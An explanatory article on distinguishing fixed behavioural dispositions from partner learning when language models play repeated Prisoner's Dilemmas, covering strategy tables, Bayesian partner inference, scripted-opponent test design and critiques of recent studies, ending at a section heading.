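# How to tell fixed dispositions from adaptation to the partner when language models play repeated games

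## What the two explanations say, and why a cooperation rate cannot choose between them

A repeated game is a game that the same two players play many times, each knowing what happened in earlier rounds. Economists and biologists have long used such games to study cooperation. More recently, researchers have run them on large language models, partly because companies have begun to use these models as agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people. In each round of a typical experiment, the model receives a prompt with the rules and the moves and outcomes so far, then replies with its next move. Its cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which it chose the cooperative move.

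Suppose a model cooperates in 80% of rounds. One explanation is that it has a fixed disposition, meaning behaviour that comes from training and that it brings to every partner. The partner is the other player, which may be a script, a person or another model. The other explanation is that the model works out during the game what this partner is like and adjusts. Either could produce the 80% rate. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the partner changes, and anyone who wants to deploy the model among strangers needs a prediction for that case.

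### The game and five ways to play it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s, and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) uses them with language models.

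In any single round, defecting earns more than cooperating, 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Repeating the game can give them a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later. That reason can fail if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a self-interested player defects there. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure cooperation in the final round, so the player defects in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Experimenters can block it by leaving the end open. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*,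 Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told their model in every round that the game had a 70% chance of continuing.

Five strategies come up often in this literature. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, and each pair gives the strategy's own last move first and its partner's second.

| Strategy | First move | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
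| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Strictly, its move depends on all the earlier rounds, but its row in the table holds as long as neither player makes a move by accident. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

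Win-stay lose-shift is a fixed rule that can look like adaptation to the partner. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, credited it with two advantages over tit-for-tat: it corrects occasional mistakes, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, each keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. If one of two win-stay lose-shift players defects by accident, the other earns 0 and switches to defection, while the one who slipped earns 5 and keeps defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Against a partner who always cooperates, an accidental defection earns 5, which counts as a win, so the win-stay lose-shift player defects from then on. It is applying the same rule it applies to everyone, though an observer might think it had learned that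 this partner could be exploited.

A player can earn more points by knowing the partner's strategy. With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts 3.3 more rounds on average, counting the current one. A player who has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner can expect 10 more points by continuing to cooperate, about 9.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation, and 7.3 by defecting throughout. Defecting throughout is the worst of these three options against tit-for-tat, but it is the best reply to a partner who always cooperates, where it earns 16.7.

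A belief about the partner can produce cooperation even where backward induction rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues for games of known length. If a rational player believes, even falsely, that the partner may be playing tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both players defect only near the end. Such players would have a high cooperation rate without any preference for cooperation itself.

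### Where in a language model the learning could take place

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same while it plays, so everything it learns about a partner during a game comes from the history, the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues ran ten-round games, adding each round's choices and scores to the prompt for the next round. They note that any learning about past interactions happens within that text. Without the history, every round is like the first round with a new partner. A shortened history has a similar but milder effect. Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed their model only the ten most recent rounds of a thirty-round game, so a betrayal in round 2 was no longer in the prompt by round 13.

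Fixed dispositions and the ability to adapt within a game are both products of training, so the two explanations don't differ simply in whether the behaviour came from training. The clearest demonstration that training can produce this ability comes from small networks, not language models. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple partners defined by five random probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of partner they faced. Agents that the team trained only against the random partners could identify a partner from its moves and shift to the best reply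 within a single game, with their weights frozen.

Agents in the mixed pool ended up cooperating. When Weis and colleagues removed the varied partners, or told the agents at the start whom they faced, the agents ended up in mutual defection. They conclude that agents learn to infer a partner's strategy only when training makes it necessary. That conclusion is natural, but it goes beyond the data, because in both comparisons they measured cooperation and not inference.

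Under both explanations, training set the model's weights. The explanations differ on whether the model computes a move directly from the history of play or first uses that history to estimate what its partner is like, then bases its move on the estimate.

### Three accounts, stated formally

Singh and colleagues define a strategy as a mapping from the history of play, *h*, to a probability of cooperating in the next round, and everything below is a strategy in that sense. A disposition can take two forms, so with adaptation there are three accounts.

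An unconditional tendency is a rate of cooperating that does not depend on what the partner does:

P(cooperate | *h*) = *p*

A player that always cooperates has a cooperation rate of *p* = 1, one that always defects has *p* = 0, and one that flips a coin has *p* = 0.5. The rate might also vary with the round number without depending on the partner, as it would for a model that defects in the last round of every game.

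A reaction rule is a fixed mapping from recent moves to the next move:

P(cooperate | *h*) = *r*(the last *k* rounds of *h*)

Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift have *k* = 1, so each is defined by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) write tit-for-tat as 1, 0, 1, 0 in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A player with a reaction rule responds to the partner, but *r* is the same function for every partner and does not change with play.

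Partner learning puts a step in between. The player has a set of partner types it considers possible and a prior probability for each type. It revises these by Bayes' rule:

P(type | *h*) ∝ P(type) × P(the partner's moves in *h* | type)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing by the total over all types turns the products into probabilities. The next move then depends on the history only by way of this distribution:

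P(cooperate | *h*) = *f*(the distribution over types given *h*)

For example, suppose there are two types of partner, one who always cooperates and one who cooperates half the time, each with a prior probability of 0.5. The partner cooperates three times. The first type does this with probability 1, and the second with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8. The probability that the partner always cooperates rises to 0.67 after one cooperation, 0.80 after two, and 1 / (1 + 1/8) = 8/9, or 0.89, after three. A single defection at any point would reduce it to zero.

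This learner's moves would not show that it is learning. Neither type reacts to anything, so defecting is the best reply to both, and a points-maximiser would defect at both 0.50 and 0.89. An evaluator who looked only at the moves would record "always defects".

A learner's beliefs about its partner affect its behaviour only when the candidate types call for different replies. Suppose tit-for-tat replaces "always cooperates" as a candidate, and the learner itself has cooperated in all three rounds. The same update then gives tit-for-tat a probability of 0.89. If the learner must choose between cooperating throughout and defecting throughout, with the 70% chance of another round, cooperating is better whenever the probability of tit-for-tat exceeds about 0.65. The three rounds of evidence raise that probability from 0.50 to 0.89, so the learner switches from defecting to cooperating.

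A partner learner's moves are also a function of the history, so if *k* can be arbitrarily large, partner learning is formally just a very long reaction rule, and no pattern of moves could rule out a sufficiently long rule. The distinction therefore has to rest on how the next move depends on the history. Under a short rule, the same recent moves give the same next move whatever came before. For a learner, earlier rounds also matter, in proportion to how well they discriminate between partner types. Grim trigger is harder to classify because a defection twenty rounds ago still determines its play, though it estimates nothing. It differs from a learner in that it responds to a single defection the same way after fifty cooperations as after two.

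A learner that starts out confident that its partner is cooperative would also be hard to tell apart from a player with a fixed tendency to cooperate, at least over a short game against a mostly friendly partner. Suppose the learner assumes its partner is one of two types, one that cooperates 90% of the time and one that cooperates 10% of the time, and its prior favours the cooperative type by 99 to 1. After two straight defections, it still gives the cooperative type a 55% chance. Only a third defection lowers that to 12%.

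### One rate, several players

In ten-round games where half the partners always cooperate and half always defect, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in all ten rounds with each cooperator and only in the first round with each defector, so its average cooperation rate is 55%. A player that ignores its partner and cooperates with probability 0.55 also averages 55%. So does a learner that starts by cooperating and then adapts to its partner. If the partner defects in the first round, the learner concludes that the partner always defects, and defects from then on. If the partner cooperates, the learner keeps cooperating because the partner might be playing tit-for-tat.

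If all the partners defect, the player with the unconditional tendency still cooperates 55% of the time, while the tit-for-tat player and the learner drop to 10%. Telling those two apart requires a different partner, such as one that defects only in round 5. The tit-for-tat player defects in round 6, but the learner, if it allows for accidents, may keep cooperating because it has seen four cooperations and only one defection.

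Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 across 25 models, and attributes them to dispositions. The rates alone don't justify that explanation. Affonso also calculates how often each model cooperated after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. These conditional cooperation rates are more informative. They can reveal an unconditional tendency, but they help less in distinguishing a reaction rule from partner learning, because both make cooperation depend on what the partner did.

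*SODE* (2026), a framework for analysing social behaviour in language-model agents, aims to test whether agents adapt to their opponents "rather than relying on static strategies". One of its measures is the difference between an agent's cooperation with generous partners and its cooperation with extortionate ones, who cooperate just enough to keep the other player cooperating. Another is the difference between an agent's cooperation after mutual cooperation and its cooperation after being exploited. Tit-for-tat is a static strategy, yet it gets the highest possible score on the second measure, because it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after being exploited. It would also cooperate less with the extortionate partner, because it returns each defection. A high score on these measures is therefore evidence against an unconditional tendency, but it doesn't show whether the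 agent is following a fixed rule or learning.

The points a model earns don't distinguish the two explanations either. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) observes that a model may do well by exploiting regularities in moves and rewards without inferring anything about what its opponent believes.

### When watching the partner is not enough

Partner learning also has a limit that doesn't depend on the learner's ability. If a player never defects, a tit-for-tat partner and an always-cooperate partner will both cooperate in every round. The record has probability 1 under either strategy, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them at their prior value, however many rounds are played. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift produce the same record, so a player who only cooperates cannot distinguish between four of the five strategies in the table above.

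One remedy is a trial defection. A partner that always cooperates will cooperate in the next round, while tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift will all defect. The player's loss depends on the partner's strategy. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, a loss of one point. Against grim trigger, a single defection ends cooperation for good, so with twenty rounds left the player earns at most 24 points instead of 60. A single defection also doesn't distinguish the three strategies that retaliate. If the player cooperates in the following round, tit-for-tat then returns to cooperation, while grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift keep defecting. Separating these two requires a round of mutual defection, after which win-stay lose-shift cooperates and grim trigger does not.

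The other remedy is to wait for players to make mistakes. Kim and colleagues analyzed an observer who watches pairs of players, all following one unknown strategy, where each intended move goes wrong with a small probability ε. Tit-for-tat is easy to identify because its players copy each error back and forth until all four outcomes are equally common. Always cooperate and win-stay lose-shift are harder to tell apart, because both produce almost nothing but mutual cooperation and differ only after an error, which is rare. The observer needs many more than 1/ε observations to distinguish them, so well over a hundred if one move in a hundred goes wrong. Confusing the two matters because the best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect, while the best reply to win-stay lose-shift is to play the same strategy, provided that cooperating means giving up little enough of one's own payoff.

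Experiments with language models are often far shorter than that. Akata and colleagues used ten rounds and set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero, removing most accidents on the model's side. Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that several types of partner can be "observationally equivalent" within a ten-round window, so a model that gives the true type a low probability has not necessarily reasoned badly. The same problem arises when both players defect. Once a player and a tit-for-tat partner are stuck in mutual defection, ten rounds of it look the same as ten rounds against a partner who always defects. The model they tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, increasingly identified the tit-for-tat partner as one who always defects.

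An evaluator studying a model is in the same position as a player studying a partner. If the model plays only with cooperators, a long run of cooperation is equally consistent with an unconditional cooperator, three reaction rules and a cautious learner. The evaluator's one advantage is control over the partner and the prompt.

### What each account predicts

An evaluator can change the partner, the earlier history (while keeping the latest moves the same), the partner identity stated in the prompt, or other parts of the prompt, such as its wording or the persona assigned to the model. The two explanations predict different results for each change, but no single change is enough to decide between them.

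A change in cooperation can fit both explanations. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Models from the Falcon, Gemma and Qwen families stayed highly cooperative in both conditions, which looks like an unconditional tendency. The human drop fits partner learning, but shuffling also removes any future with the same partner, which is reason enough to defect without having learned anything. In 2023 experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again after one defection, much like grim trigger. When told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it was cooperating again by round 3. The statement may have changed how the model interpreted the defection, or it may only have triggered a more forgiving rule. Timing can help distinguish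 these possibilities, because a statement that only shifts a learner's prior should matter less as informative rounds accumulate. A statement that replaces one rule with another should matter as much in round 50 as in round 2.

| What the evaluator changes | Unconditional tendency | Reaction rule | Partner learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Same cooperation rate with everyone | Overall rate changes; the response to any given recent moves stays the same | The response to the same recent moves comes to differ between partners as the run goes on |
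| Earlier history, latest moves held the same | No effect | No effect beyond the last *k* rounds (grim trigger: any earlier defection by the partner matters, and one is as bad as ten) | Next move changes if the earlier rounds favour a different type of partner |
| The partner's declared identity | No effect, unless the label itself sets the rate | No effect, unless the label selects another rule | Large effect at first, fading as evidence accumulates; "this is a new partner" makes the old rounds count for less |
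| Persona or wording of the prompt | Rate may shift, by the same amount for every partner | Rule may shift, and stays shifted all game | Prior may shift, and evidence then wears the difference away; a change in what the model is trying to achieve would last |

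## Playing the model against scripted opponents

The partner is the easiest thing on that list to change. A scripted opponent follows a known program, so the evaluator knows why it made each move and can test every model under the same conditions. The test is also cheap. Affonso ran 51,906 games with 25 models for $1,950.

### Checking that the model can play

A model that misreads the payoffs or loses track of who defected still returns a legal move, so its misunderstanding can look like a strategy. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested for this with Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In every round of three 100-round games, they asked about the rules (what is the lowest payoff in a single round?), the history (what did player A do in round 5?) and the running totals (how many points does player B have?). With the final prompt, the models answered most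 questions correctly 80% to 100% of the time. Llama 2 did much worse with an earlier prompt that left out the totals, because it had to add up the points itself. It was close to perfect once the prompt included them.

Correct answers don't guarantee that the model uses the history well. Against a script that always defected, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about five to ten rounds. With the full history in its prompt, it then drifted back and was always cooperating after round 50. When Fontana and colleagues showed it only the ten latest rounds, it kept defecting. They suspect the drift came from a preference for positive words combined with trouble reading long prompts. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did not drift back. Showing only recent rounds is a reasonable fix for a weak model, but it also removes evidence that a model would need to learn about its partner.

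The evaluator's software can introduce errors. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) reexamined the raw transcripts from their own study of seven models. A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer had left some models with empty replies, and the program had silently substituted a fixed move for each one. They had to withdraw their published profile of one model, Kimi K2. Evaluators should log unreadable answers and exclude them from the analysis, and should read some transcripts before computing anything.

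### Scripts, rounds and runs

Four scripts make a reasonable minimum: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and a random player. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used these four with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The always-cooperate script shows whether the model exploits a partner that never retaliates, and the always-defect script shows how soon it stops cooperating with one that never reciprocates. Tit-for-tat shows whether the pair can sustain cooperation. The random player defects without provocation and then cooperates again, which exposes the model to sequences that the other three may never produce.

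A larger set of scripts does not always cover more strategies. Affonso used 13 scripts in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but one of them, "mirror", copies the partner's last move, so it is identical to tit-for-tat after the first round. Another, "suspicious tit-for-tat", differs from tit-for-tat only in opening with a defection.

If the prompt states the number of rounds, the evaluator can look for defection at the end. Otherwise the model can't tell which round is last, so it has no starting point for backward induction. In their first release, Pechon-Elkins and Chun mistakenly described their games as having a random length with a known upper limit, and they scored cooperation against the prediction of mutual defection. In fact every game lasted 15 rounds and the prompt didn't mention length. Cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15 looked irrational under the first description, but they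 are unremarkable when the model hasn't been told how long the game will last.

Precision depends on the number of runs, not rounds, because one early defection can determine the next nine moves. Ye and colleagues made 30 runs per condition and treated the run as the unit of analysis. Affonso's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.5% over 72 ten-round runs, has a 95% confidence interval from 63.8% to 79.3%. Treating the 720 rounds as independent would wrongly narrow that interval to about 68% to 75%.

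### Four rates, and the partners behind them

Four cooperation rates summarise a set of runs. The first-round rate measures what the model does before it has seen any of its partner's moves. The two conditional rates, P(C | C) and P(C | D), measure how often it cooperates after the partner has cooperated or defected. The last-round rate, where the model knows which round is last, shows what it does when nobody can retaliate. The evaluator should leave the last round out of the conditional rates or report it separately. In Affonso's data, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after 77.5% of its partners' cooperative moves, but never in round 10. Without that round, its rate would be about 87% if the partners' cooperative moves were spread evenly over the game.

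The overall cooperation rate depends on these numbers and on the partners. If the partner cooperates in a share *q* of rounds, then after the first round the model's expected rate is

*q* × P(C | C) + (1 − *q*) × P(C | D)

The evaluator's choice of scripts strongly affects *q*. In the first section's ten-round example, tit-for-tat averaged 55% because half its opponents always cooperated and half always defected. If 80% always cooperate and the rest always defect, the same strategy averages 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 10% = 82%. If the shares are reversed, it averages 28%.

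By the same arithmetic, a faultless tit-for-tat player facing Affonso's 13 scripts in equal numbers would cooperate in about 79% of rounds, assuming that scripts open with cooperation unless their description says otherwise. A cooperation rate in the seventies against such a mix is therefore what strict reciprocity would produce, and does not mean that the player is generous that often.

Varying how often a scripted partner cooperates reveals more about a model than its average cooperation rate does. Fontana and colleagues used scripts that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they raised from 0 to 1. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability. Llama 3 nearly always cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, but less than 30% of the time with any other partner. Grim trigger, which defects permanently after the partner's first defection, would behave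 much the same way, since even a partner that cooperates 90% of the time will usually defect early in a 100-round game. GPT-3.5 cooperated 20% to 40% of the time with hostile partners and did not reach full cooperation even with a partner that never defected. Llama 2's cooperation followed an S-shaped curve. It almost never cooperated until the partner cooperated 40% of the time, and its cooperation rose steeply as the partner's rate went from 60% to 70%.

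Llama 2's S-shaped curve excludes any rule that depends only on the partner's last move. Such a rule must produce a straight line, because *q* in the formula above is the script's setting. The S-shape does not establish that the model learns about its partner, because a fixed rule that cooperates if the partner has defected few enough times in the last ten rounds bends the line in the same way. The model was also not adjusting in order to earn more. A random partner does not respond to the model's moves, so a points-maximiser that had worked this out would defect at every setting.

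### Fitting strategies to the moves

Conditional rates discard most of the sequence. Strategy frequency estimation, a method used by experimental economists, uses all of it. Given a list of candidate strategies, it estimates which mixture of them best explains the observed runs. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, describe it using six candidates: the five strategies in the first section's table and a variant of grim trigger that punishes for two rounds and then cooperates again.

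For each run and each candidate, the evaluator feeds the actual history into the candidate and counts the rounds in which the candidate's move matches the player's. The method assumes that a player following a strategy slips with some probability γ in each round. If candidate *k* matches *m* of *n* moves, the likelihood of the run under *k* is

L(run | *k*) = (1 − γ)^*m* × γ^(*n* − *m*)

The method then picks the error rate γ and the shares π of the candidates that make all the runs together most likely, by maximising the sum over runs of

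ln( Σ π(*k*) × L(run | *k*) )

where Σ runs over the candidates. Suppose γ is 0.05, and in a ten-round run tit-for-tat matches nine moves and grim trigger seven. Each extra match multiplies the likelihood by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the run favours tit-for-tat by 19², or 361 to 1.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) tested it on 32 simulated players who followed four known strategies in shares of 18.8%, 28.1%, 37.5% and 15.6%. The average estimates were 18.9%, 28.1%, 37.2% and 15.8%. The assumption that all players make errors equally often is easy to relax. Bland's *Heterogeneous Trembles and Model Selection in the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method* compared 60 versions of the model on human data and selected one in which error rates vary by strategy.

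A bigger problem is that some histories of play fit several strategies equally well. Anwar and Georgalos had people play against the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The estimated share of tit-for-tat in the model's play was 90.3% without chat, 47.3% with chat before the first round and 64.2% with chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos attribute these differences to the histories the model encountered rather than to a change in its strategy. Five of the six candidate strategies prescribe the same moves until somebody defects, and chat made defection rarer. About 16% of rounds came after a defection when there was chat, compared with 46.5% when there was none. Evaluators can address this problem by using scripted opponents that defect as often as the analysis requires.

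An evaluator can't identify a strategy that is missing from the list of candidates, however many defections the game includes. Consider a player that defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, and suppose the candidates are the five strategies in the first section's table. Against a random partner that cooperates 80% of the time, this player's moves differ from always cooperate in 4% of rounds and from tit-for-tat in 16%, so the method classifies it as an unconditional cooperator. Against a partner that cooperates 20% of the time, the figures are 64% and 16%, so the method classifies it as tit-for-tat, even though the player's rule hasn't changed.

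This could well have happened in Fontana and colleagues' experiment. The strategy that best fitted Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 changed from grim trigger to always cooperate once the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time. Fontana and colleagues describe this as a shift in the models' strategy, but a single rule outside their list, such as the counting rule above, could produce the same change in the best-fitting strategy.

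A trained classifier, like a comparison of likelihoods, can only choose among the strategies it was given. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a neural network on simulated players of four standard strategies and applied it to language models. It identified the simulated players' strategies about 94% of the time, even when 5% of their moves were errors. Among the language-model games it classified with more than 90% confidence, it labelled 46.5% of Llama 3.1 405B's and 34.1% of GPT-4o's as win-stay lose-shift. But that confidence is relative to the other three strategies, so a player using a fifth strategy can score 95% for win-stay lose-shift because the other three fit even worse.

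A high estimated error rate can be a sign that the mixture is missing a strategy, since moves that the included strategies don't explain tend to be counted as errors. GPT-5.2's rate was low, between 2.4% and 3.4%. A stricter check is to fit the mixture on some scripts and predict the model's moves against a script left out of the fit.

### Affonso's 25 models

Affonso's study, from April 2026, is the broadest to test language models against scripted opponents. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, from auctions and bargaining to trust games. The prompts gave the rules, the full history and the number of rounds, and labeled the options with neutral letters. Models differed little in coordination games, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85. Their average cooperation rates over ten games, four of them versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, varied far more, from 1.5% to 71.5%. Affonso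 calls the resulting profiles "strategic personalities" and reports that a model's developer is the best predictor of its profile.

These numbers come from two designs. In the first, 16 mostly smaller models played one another, copies of themselves and the scripts, with five runs for each combination. In the second, nine frontier models played only the scripts, with one run for each combination. The overall ranking combines both groups, so it compares models that faced different opponents.

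Affonso's counts show that this has a large effect. Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 469 of the 648 rounds that preceded one of its moves, or 72%. The partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in the first design, cooperated in 2,382 of 4,752, or 50%. After the first round, Opus 4.6 cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37%. If Haiku had kept its own conditional rates but met partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated 51% of the time, closing nearly half the gap. Haiku caused some of the difference between the partners, because tit-for-tat and similar scripts return its defections. Even so, Affonso's suggestion that cooperation grows with capacity among Anthropic's models rests on a comparison across the two designs.

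The conditional rates are better evidence. Affonso sorts the models into types by their replies to cooperation and defection:

| Type | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Above 60% | Below 10% | 10 | Claude Opus 4.6: 92.8%, 4.5% |
| Grudge-holder | Above 60% | Below 3% | 3 | Gemini 3 Flash: 83.6%, 0.3% |
| Moderate reciprocator | 40% or more | Lower than after cooperation, but misses the strict criteria | 6 | GPT-4o Mini: 67.2%, 18.3% |
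| Weak reciprocator | 20% to 40% | Lower than after cooperation | 2 | GPT-5.3: 34.0%, 1.8% |
| Unconditional defector | Below 20% | Below 10% | 3 | GPT-5 Nano: 2.1%, 1.0% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Lower than after defection | Higher than after cooperation | 1 | Llama 3.3 70B: 14.3%, 22.2% |

For most of the 25 models, these rates rule out an unconditional tendency. GPT-5 Nano comes closest to having one. The finer distinctions are less certain. Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but a perfect tit-for-tat player would be put in the same category, because it also never cooperates right after a defection. To tell the two apart, we need to see how the model responds to a partner that defected earlier and has since returned to cooperation. The category's boundary also depends on very few moves. Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, cooperated after about five of 181 defections, and Opus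 4.6 after about eight of 179. GPT-4.1 did so after about three of 195, which should make it a grudge-holder by Affonso's threshold, yet it is listed among the strict reciprocators.

Llama 3.3 70B is the exception, and Affonso considers contrarian reasoning or a side effect of training as possible explanations. A simpler possibility is that the model misread the history. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next, which would make the history hard to follow, although the methods section describes one pair of letters per run. Affonso describes no comprehension test. Opus 4.6 evidently could follow the history, since its replies to cooperation and defection differ by 88 points, but Llama's replies don't show that it could.

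Affonso also compares successive versions of models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. All six were in the first design, so these comparisons are fairer than the overall ranking. The defection rate rises from 49.7% for GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% for GPT-5 Mini, so Affonso overstates the change in warning that a company switching from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The 33-fold figure is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which is a smaller class of model.

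The larger models, all tested in the second design, show no steady trend in cooperation across versions. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and its successor, 3.1 Pro, 35.7%. One version step can evidently shift the rate by 20 points or more in either direction, so none of these figures should be applied to a later model without a new test.

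Affonso acknowledges a further limit for the frontier models. With only one run per combination of model, game and script, nobody can tell whether a model's response to a particular script is real or due to chance, so only averages over many scripts count as evidence. Affonso had also registered tests with other cover stories, goals and personality prompts but did not run them at scale, so the "personalities" are profiles under one style of prompt.

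### Does cooperation in the last round reveal a value?

Affonso's most striking claim concerns round 10 of the ten-round games, which the prompt identified as the last. People typically cooperate there 10% to 20% of the time. The models varied far more:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
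| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

A supplementary note says that such figures are based on 7 to 20 games per model. That must be an error, because the run counts given elsewhere range from 56 to 616 per model and add up to exactly the 7,668 games in the whole analysis.

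Affonso suggests that cooperation is a terminal value for the Claude models, meaning that they value it for its own sake even when it can bring no later reward. Affonso concedes that the design cannot rule out that these models are just not inclined to apply backward induction here. The last round alone requires hardly any induction, though, because the model only has to use the fact that no round follows.

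The second explanation fits the results at least as well. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 runs in round 9 and in 41 of 72 in round 10, as one would expect if it reacted to its partner by a rule that doesn't depend on the round number. Tit-for-tat is such a rule and involves no values, yet it would cooperate in round 10 about 73% of the time against Affonso's 13 scripts. Opus 4.6's 56.9% cooperation rate in round 10 is also probably an average of two very different rates. If it replied in that round as it did in the rest of the game, it cooperated with nearly all the partners that had just cooperated and almost none of those that had just defected. Any value behind that behavior would be closer to returning good treatment than to cooperation for its own sake.

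Other work shows that a model can keep cooperating through the final round without placing special value on cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with at most 32 billion parameters play a game in which four players contribute to a common fund. The models contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite game than a finite one, but their contributions did not drop when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of cooperation suited to the kind of game and do not work out how much to contribute in the current round.

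There is a theoretical counterpart in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), which considers players who must follow grim trigger with the same probability at every point in the game. Such a player cannot defect in the last round only, because becoming less cooperative there means becoming less cooperative everywhere. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if

(*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*)

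where *H* is the number of rounds, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *T* for defecting alone. With payoffs of 3, 1 and 5, this holds for any game of three rounds or more. Players who care only about points, but have one rule for the whole game, can thus cooperate to the end.

The text the Claude models wrote before moving gives Affonso's account some support, because it mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But a model can write such words alongside a move it would have made anyway. Sonnet 4.5 fits neither account well. It comes from the same developer as Opus 4.6 and has nearly the same overall cooperation rate, yet its cooperation halved in round 10. This suggests that if training instilled a terminal value in the Claude models, it did so unevenly, and that the other explanation, that these models ignore the round number, does not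 hold for Sonnet 4.5.

A better test would weaken one explanation without affecting the other. The evaluator could have the model state, before it moves, that no further round will follow and which move earns more. That prompt should reduce cooperation that comes from a habit of ignoring the round number, but not cooperation that comes from a value. A single-round game with the same payoffs would also work, since it has no later rounds. The 38-game battery also includes centipede games, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and backward induction implies ending it at once. If a model stops early there but cooperates in round 10 of a Prisoner's Dilemma, it can evidently do the reasoning, which would strengthen the case that its cooperation comes from a value.

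The Gemini results are similarly ambiguous. Affonso likens Gemini 3 Pro's drop in cooperation from 54.1% to zero to the late defection in Kreps and colleagues' result, which depends on what the players believe about each other. But a fixed rule, "reciprocate, and defect in the last round", produces the same drop without any belief about the partner.

### Why a high rate of reciprocation fits both explanations

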